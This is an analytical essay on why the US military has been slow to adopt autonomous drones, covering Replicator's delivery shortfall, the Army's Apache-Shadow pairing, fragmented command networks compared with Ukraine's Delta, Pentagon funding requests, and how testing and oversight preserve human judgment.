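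Deception seems the least likely of the three limits to disappear as AI improves. Today's software would probably notice a walking cardboard box, but the enemy can look for a new trick whenever an old one fails. A trick that works on one drone will tend to work on every drone running the same program until engineers fix the program. Human pilots fall for decoys too, but they don't all make the same mistake.

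These technical limits mostly delay armies that care what else their weapons might hit. They don't prevent an army from using an autonomous weapon that works poorly. Russia's V2U carries a computer that anyone can buy, and the drone that struck the gas station in Zaporizhzhia apparently chose its target by itself.

### Replicator's missing thousands

In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a program to give American forces "multiple thousands" of cheap, expendable autonomous systems within two years. It was meant to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. By the deadline the Pentagon had apparently delivered only hundreds, according to current and former officials cited by DefenseScoop (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is classified.

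Hicks and Sherman (2026), in *Move Fast and Scale*, give the other side. Hicks ran the program and Sherman wrote her speeches, so neither is neutral. They say Replicator was on track when they left the Pentagon in January 2025. They also quote a former official who said that when he left that summer, the military had received hundreds of systems and had thousands more on contract. They don't know whether Replicator met its target in August or, if it didn't, why. Both accounts can be true, because a drone on contract may take many months to arrive.

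Money was a problem from the start. Hicks launched Replicator between annual budgets, just after Senate appropriators had objected to giving the Pentagon general authority to start new programs mid-year. The team therefore had to use money already in the budget or ask Congress to move some. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists a $300 million transfer request for 2023, $200 million for 2024, and a request for $500 million for 2025.

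Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that this arrangement slowed it down. Because the money came through the Army, Navy and Air Force, the team had to use those services' existing contracts. A committee of officers from the services chose the drones, and they may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Most of the drones delivered were Switchblades, flying munitions that cost about $100,000 each. Separate offices managed the Switchblade's airframe and its explosive.

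Price explains only part of the shortfall. Replicator had spent $500 million by April 2025, according to a senator whom Hicks and Sherman quote, enough to buy 5,000 Switchblades. Some of the money went to other things, including unmanned boats and software. American factories were also unprepared, because Chinese companies dominate the market for small drones and many of their parts. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive".

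The Switchblade was a strange choice for a program inspired by Ukraine, where it had performed poorly. Its early tests hadn't prepared it for Russian jamming. A $1,000 Ukrainian quadcopter wouldn't have been a good substitute, since a war with China would probably involve much longer distances. The services already knew how to buy the Switchblade, but it wasn't suited to that war either.

Replicator's numbers are also a poor measure of how many weapons could choose their own targets. One of the selected drones, Anduril's Altius, can count as autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on the rules its users follow.

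The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and handed its work to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. That December, the commander of American forces in the Pacific still described the effort as "very much alive", according to Hicks and Sherman. The Washington Times reports that supporters think it succeeded in changing how the Pentagon buys new technology. They may be right, but Replicator gave units drones without any new doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight, so buying drones faster could still leave soldiers unsure how to use them.

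### The helicopter crews who left their drones behind

The Army's pairing of Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones lasted much longer than Replicator, and Steckler served in a squadron that used it. The idea came from Iraq, where a unit called Task Force ODIN teamed drones with Apaches in 2006. A.T. Ball, the retired colonel who commanded the aviation brigade involved, says this raised the share of successful missions from 80% to as much as 95%. If so, the drones prevented up to three-quarters of the failures.

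In 2014 the Army began putting Apache helicopters and Shadow drones in the same units, partly to make up for the scout helicopters it was retiring. A Shadow would fly ahead, find a target and mark it, so the Apache could fire from behind cover. An Apache pilot could also take control of the drone from the cockpit.

The Shadow couldn't keep up with the Apache. It took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some wind and rain that the Apache could handle. If the link between them failed, the Apache's crew had to fix it while flying their own aircraft and watching its sensors. The Shadow was supposed to help them see more, but it added to their work when they were busiest. Some units stopped taking their Shadows to war because more reliable drones were available there.

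The Shadow aircraft was useful in one job and a burden in another. Jim Lollar, a former operator, told Steckler that infantry units had treated it as a "valued asset" for watching an area, while aviation units saw it as "just a liability".

The Army continued the pairing until 2025. Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who report success and gives junior leaders no good way to report failure. The Army named his squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly because of its commitment to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing the program's end, the Army was still publishing papers praising it. By then the Army had spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

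This is one former officer's explanation. The Army might say it kept the Shadow because it had nothing better to replace the scout helicopters, but that wouldn't explain why it kept praising a drone that units were leaving at home.

The Shadow wasn't an autonomous weapon, but the same habit would be dangerous with one. Nathan Wood argues that limits set before launch can count as control, but this is true only if the commander knows in what conditions a weapon fails. A commander can't know that a drone mistakes tractors for tanks if the units that discovered this reported that everything went well.

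### Why the drones can't share a network

An army that wants to use thousands of drones together also has to connect them. Ukraine uses about 400 types. Linking each type directly to every other would take 79,800 links, though in practice many pairs would never need one. Connecting them all to one shared system would take only 400.

According to CSIS, Ukraine's shared system, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made to show soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them. Developers then added what front-line units needed, such as live video, secure messages, and tools to keep friendly drones out of each other's way. Delta handled drones and other modern sensors first and later connected to older equipment such as NATO's military data links.

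The Pentagon began with a plan to connect all its forces, called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. In March 2026 it made Maven the plan's central system. But the Navy also has Project Overmatch, the Air Force has its Advanced Battle Management System, and the Army is building Next Generation Command and Control, even though it has its own Maven contract. Maven was designed for intelligence and targeting, and CSIS says it wasn't meant to plan missions or direct thousands of drones at once.

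Drone makers add to the problem. AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, sells control software called AV_Halo COMMAND, and Anduril sells Lattice. CSIS says each company solves the problem only for its own drones.

CSIS wants an Army surveillance drone to be able to direct a Navy munition that is closer to the target. Suppose the drone's operator finds a missile launcher but has to read its position over the radio to a Navy operator, who types it into another program. If this takes three minutes and the launcher is driving at 40 kilometres an hour, it will have moved two kilometres by the time the Navy has its position. The Navy operator also gets only the coordinates, without the video that would show whether a bus has stopped beside the launcher.

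Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that Delta connects "every single drone, every sensor, and every shooting platform" in one network. In May 2026, companies tried to get their systems to exchange data at an Army event called Operation Jailbreak. CSIS calls this a step in the right direction but only a patch.

The comparison with Ukraine is somewhat unfair. Ukraine could build from scratch, while the United States has to connect ships and aircraft bought over several decades. Delta also hasn't made Ukraine's drones autonomous, since one attack still takes several people. A shared network mainly helps those people see what others have seen, which may improve their decisions whether or not software replaces them.

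Connecting the software is only part of integration. Steckler describes drones interfering with each other's radio signals, and catapults in Ukraine that break after about twenty launches. American forces also still rely largely on human air traffic controllers to keep helicopters, drones and artillery shells from colliding.

Training also takes time. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that a new first-person-view drone pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, but the US Army's new course lasts three weeks. Drones with more autonomy should require less skill from their pilots, but they will still need people who can maintain them, plan their missions and recognize malfunctions.

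### How long the barriers will last

Steckler expects adoption to usually be slow unless a catastrophic threat appears, but doesn't give a date. The best evidence against a long delay is how much the Pentagon now wants to spend. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started with about $225 million, and the request for 2027 is about $54 billion, roughly 240 times as much. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) describes the group as an attempt to fix the slow purchasing that had hurt Replicator.

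Congress may provide far less than that. Puresource News, a minor outlet, reports that only $1 billion of the request is in the regular budget. The rest depends on a reconciliation bill, a special spending bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In November the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said a $350 billion bill of this kind was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senate appropriators proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the White House's one-time requests into the regular budget, with drones among their priorities. Even $1 billion would be more than four times the group's first budget.

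The Pentagon might also give up some expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones, according to its technology chief, Emil Michael (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). The Air Force's long struggle to retire one old drone suggests that Congress might resist.

Turning money into weapons also takes time. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that almost a year after Congress passed the last large package of one-time defence money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it. The committee also criticizes how slowly lessons from recent wars reach American training and doctrine, the barrier Steckler calls integration.

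Most of the money wouldn't buy autonomy. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) breaks down a $53.6 billion request for an initiative called Drone Dominance. This is probably largely the same money as the group's request. It includes $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems and $14.4 billion to defend against them, but only $4.5 billion, or 8%, for "collaborative autonomy", meaning drones that work together.

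Oliverio also describes an Army plan to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. At that price, most will probably need pilots. Steckler similarly expects the United States to have many cheap drones that people control and far fewer large autonomous ones.

Reorganization could speed up adoption. In July Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single, direct-reporting manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). A four-star officer would lead the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, and the Pentagon intends to nominate its first permanent commander by 7 January, according to Vincent. Congress has to authorize a new combatant command, but the idea has support there. The Senate Armed Services Committee included one in its version of the defence bill in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

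A single commander could make the services agree on one network, which funding has not achieved so far. But the new command could also become one more organization with its own software. Its official mission is to build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems and get them into use quickly, so its staff may feel more pressure to deliver drones than to connect them.

Small companies can already move much faster than Replicator did. SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. Copying a working weapon is easier than inventing a new one, but LUCAS shows that the Pentagon doesn't have to be slow.

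A major war would probably do the most to speed up the adoption of full autonomy. Ukraine's leaders at first resisted small piloted drones, then adopted them to avoid losing more territory. Ukraine also cut the time to test and approve an unmanned system from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That works for a cheap drone with a pilot, but an autonomous drone that goes wrong might attack the wrong people before anyone can withdraw it.

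Wars don't always bring quick change. Hicks and Sherman praise the mine-resistant vehicles that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan, which reduced casualties by about 75% compared with the older Humvees. Steckler says that years of delay in supplying them caused hundreds of deaths. Both can be right, since the military moved quickly once its leaders insisted, but they took years to insist. In the Second World War the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before finishing its tests, and lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire.

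Steckler is probably right that the United States won't soon have large numbers of small drones that can do a skilled pilot's whole job. Crude autonomy could arrive much sooner, especially in a war where jamming made piloted drones useless. A drone that flies to an area and attacks anything shaped like a vehicle needs neither Delta nor a model that can reason. An army under enough pressure might accept the drone's mistakes.

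### Which delays protect human judgment

Testing and oversight slow the adoption of autonomous weapons because someone has to check them, and that checking is useful. The other barriers mostly don't have that benefit. Missing data makes software less accurate, and a network that doesn't share information leaves officers knowing less.

The school in Minab may be an example. An analyst's note that the building was a school reportedly never reached the target database. If so, the fragmentation of the systems concealed the one fact that should have prevented the strike, and it didn't give anyone more time to think.

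Having to move data between systems by hand can occasionally help. An officer who has to copy coordinates from one program to another might notice that they fall in the middle of a town, whereas a shared network can send a mistake to every unit at once. But the officer might also miscopy a digit. A connected system that showed the source and age of each piece of information would give people a better chance of catching errors than one that relies on somebody happening to notice them.

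In 2024, during the fighting with Houthi forces off Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler sees this as a failure of doctrine and training, which had given the captain no reason to trust the system. It was also a sensible use of human judgment, because an officer who doesn't understand a system shouldn't have to rely on it in battle. Even with better training, the captain might have put off the update, but for better reasons.

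Partial automation can put people in a worse position than either a simple weapon or a fully autonomous one. Apache crews who had too much to do could ignore the Shadow drone. An operator responsible for ten attack drones, with three companies' software on separate screens, may find it easier to approve the drones' suggested actions. That operator would still be in the loop, but with less time and information than the pilot of a single drone.

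The Pentagon seems to be removing some of the wrong barriers first. In May 2025 it ordered a staff cut of almost 74% at its testing office, while the military services kept building separate networks. In October 2026 Hegseth urged officials to find rules that could change without new legislation, and told a panel, "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away", according to Oliverio. Officials can remove a testing rule by order in a day, but they can't get missing data or trained crews that way. If the rules go first, soldiers could end up supervising weapons that nobody has tested properly, over networks that still don't work together.

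Steckler recommends expanding the testing staff and hiring people to attack autonomous systems as an enemy would, for example by fooling their sensors. Another proposal is to let troops anonymously report equipment that doesn't work. That would be cheap, and troops might have used it to warn the Army about the Shadow years before 2025.
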